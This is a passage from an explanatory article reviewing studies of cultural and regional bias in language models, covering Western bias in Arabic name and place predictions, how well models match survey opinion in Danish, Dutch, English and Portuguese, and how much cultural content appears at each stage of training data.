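Across ten varieties, the trends correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers each country had online when linguists compiled the corpus. Differences in that number could account for about two-thirds of the variation in the trends. This fits the idea that models improve more on varieties with more web text, although the researchers counted speakers rather than pages.

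Scale did help with school subjects. On MMLU, models trained on openly licensed text began 29 percent behind in the humanities relative to science and mathematics, and ended within 5 percent. Training can therefore close gaps between fields of knowledge while leaving those between communities open.

Held and colleagues found that more text alone leaves the gaps between varieties unchanged, but they tested this on a model with only 40 million parameters. That model may have had too little capacity to learn the finer differences between varieties, however much text it read. The amount of text might still matter for a model a thousand times larger.

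### Western names in Arabic sentences

Measuring what a model favours is harder than measuring what it knows. In an early test, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) examined which names, foods and places 16 models preferred in Arabic. The researchers removed the relevant word from each of 628 social media sentences and listed about 20,000 possible replacements, each associated with Arab or Western culture. In one example, a sentence about going for a drink after prayers, models filled the gap with something alcoholic.

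The bias score is the percentage of pairings in which the model gives the Western word a higher probability than the Arab one. For sentences that clearly refer to Arab culture, it should be close to zero. Most models scored between 40 and 60 percent. Models trained only on Arabic were also biased, though generally less than multilingual models. Adding a few Arab examples to the prompt reduced the bias for most models. When writing stories, the models were also more likely to use words such as "poor" for characters with Arab names.

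Naous and colleagues then trained simple word-sequence models on six Arabic datasets to compare the sources. Wikipedia was the most Western, followed by international news and then web-crawled text, while local news and tweets were the least. A quality filter that selects for text resembling Wikipedia could therefore make an Arabic dataset more Western than the crawl it came from.

A shortage of Arab subjects in the training text seemed a natural explanation, but a later test complicates it. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) expanded the list to 58,086 words and names and added English versions. If models simply hadn't read enough about Arab places, they should have struggled with them in both languages. But when Llama 3.3 70B had to pick out a place name from a passage, the results were very different:

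| Language of the passage | Arab places | Western places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 points |
| English | 98.6% | 99.9% | 1.3 points |

Models struggle with Arabic names partly because many are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, a rice dish, also means "flipped", whereas the Arabic word for lasagna has no other meaning. As expected, models did badly on some names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large web dataset. They also did worse on names that appeared more than a million times, many of which have several meanings. Some Arab names also resemble words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script. Tokenizers that store a whole name as one token made the problem worse. More Arabic web text would help with rare names but might do little for ambiguous ones.

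How often a culture appears in the training text still matters. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) could check this directly in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* because OLMo-7B's training data is public. They asked the model about food and clothing in 110 cultures. It produced more items it had memorised in connection with a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it produced no such items for some rare cultures. It also tended to name extremely common items whichever culture the prompt mentioned.

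### Survey answers in four languages

Neither study of Arabic tested values, such as opinions on religion, family or politics. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with opinion surveys to see whether models that are better at a language also reflect its speakers' values more closely.

They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, and to write down the replies. They didn't ask for the model's own opinion, because a model's answers tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. They then compared the share of replies in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to who the people were.

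The relationship between models' language skills and how closely they matched local opinion was inconsistent. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, models with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, this was true only in English. In Dutch, the more capable OpenAI models matched opinion less well. Each family had only three models, so even the clear trends are based on few data points.

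How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its match with public opinion better than its language ability did. Models' answers varied much more when questions were reworded than the real survey's results would across repeated samples. The highest correlation with public opinion was only about 0.4.

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether models' answers were closer to American opinion than to opinion in places where the language is spoken. Five of the six models gave answers closer to American opinion in Dutch and three did in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. The amount of web text in each language can't explain that order, because Dutch has more than Danish. Portuguese was the only language they covered with most of its speakers outside the West, so their results are better evidence of an American bias within the West than of a Western bias elsewhere.

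### What post-training data leaves out

Every model in that survey comparison had gone through post-training, which could change its opinions without adding much knowledge. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) measured how much cultural material each stage of training contains. The team at Cohere's research lab used the company's Command A model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. Content counted as cultural if it dealt with topics such as customs, local facts, social preferences or stereotypes.

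| Dataset | Type | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining web text | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | instructions written by volunteers | 68.0% |
| PRISM | preferences from an international group | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | conversations between users and chatbots | 23.9% |

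Sahu and colleagues describe a steady narrowing from one stage to the next, but in their figures the preference data has a larger share of cultural content than the instruction data. The comparison with real use is more informative, since nearly a quarter of the chatbot conversations in ShareLM had cultural content, twice the share in the instruction set. Sahu and colleagues left code and tool use out of their Dolci sample, so the share in the full dataset is probably even lower.

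Much of the fall in cultural content comes from the different mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the Dolci sample but less than 0.1 percent of CulturaX. If each subject in Dolci had kept the cultural share it has in CulturaX, the total would be about 35 percent. The mix of subjects would explain about 30 of the 53 points between the two datasets. The other 23 come from less cultural content within the same subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share falls from 88 to 49 percent.

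Some of that second part may come from the method, because the researchers labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in post-training data. A page of several thousand words is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. They also counted 95 percent of translation requests as cultural, whatever the text was about, which raises the post-training figures.

The 65 percent isn't the share in a typical training mix either, because the sample has 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each other language. This gives small languages far more weight than they have on the web, which probably helps explain why India, with its many languages, is the most common location. "Cultural" also includes Western culture, so a page about Thanksgiving counts as much as one about Diwali.

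In some languages, most cultural text is nonetheless local. Among cultural pages with an identifiable location, 73 percent of those in Amharic are about Ethiopia and 74 percent of those in Portuguese are about Brazil. In English, 18 percent are about the United States and 8 percent are about India. Web text in a non-Western language can therefore teach a model about the places where people speak it, at least when the pages aren't translations.

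Sahu and colleagues tested what more languages contribute by starting with the English part of each dataset and adding the other languages from largest to smallest. The number of different places kept rising, but the cultural share soon stopped increasing. How the builders collected the text mattered more than how many languages they included. The Aya volunteers, for example, wrote their prompts from scratch.

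The labels are uncertain. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human labellers' agreement with one another on the type of cultural content ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language. The model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Human labellers agreed much more on locations, mostly above 0.7. The labels aren't reliable enough to distinguish 12 percent from 18 percent, but labelling errors are unlikely to have produced a fall from 65 percent to under 1.

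### Pretraining volume or post-training

The small share of cultural data in post-training doesn't prove that post-training makes a model more Western. A model might train on thousands of algebra problems and still retain knowledge of wedding customs in Addis Ababa. Sahu and colleagues don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites, or how much cultural data would prevent it.

Their own experiments suggest that post-training affects judgements more than facts. They trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on translated Dolci instructions, one with and one without labels marking features such as the topic, place and type of cultural content. The labels raised the score on a test of social norms in different countries from 65.4 to 73.4 percent, and on a test of stereotypes from 41.3 to 47.3 percent. The score on a test of everyday local knowledge fell from 30.0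 to 29.0 percent. Both versions began from the same pretrained model, so these differences must come from post-training.

In a second experiment, they trained a finished model further on only the cultural part of the instructions. This barely changed its scores on the cultural tests but lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Selecting cultural examples from an ordinary instruction set was evidently no substitute for collecting better ones.

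Gaps in models' knowledge therefore probably arise mainly in pretraining. The total volume of text doesn't explain these gaps well, because a larger sample of the same web adds pages about rarely covered places, as the experiment with 100 billion image-text pairs showed. The gaps seem to depend on how much of the text concerns each place and how much of it the model can retain. The critics are right that models trained on web text lack knowledge of much local life, but training on less of it wouldn't add that knowledge.

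The lean in values is harder to trace. Post-training could add a good deal to it, since the same pretrained model gave quite different answers about social norms after post-training on two versions of the same instructions. Nobody can yet say what percentage of the lean comes from post-training, because *INCLUDE-2.0* and the survey comparison tested models only after that stage.
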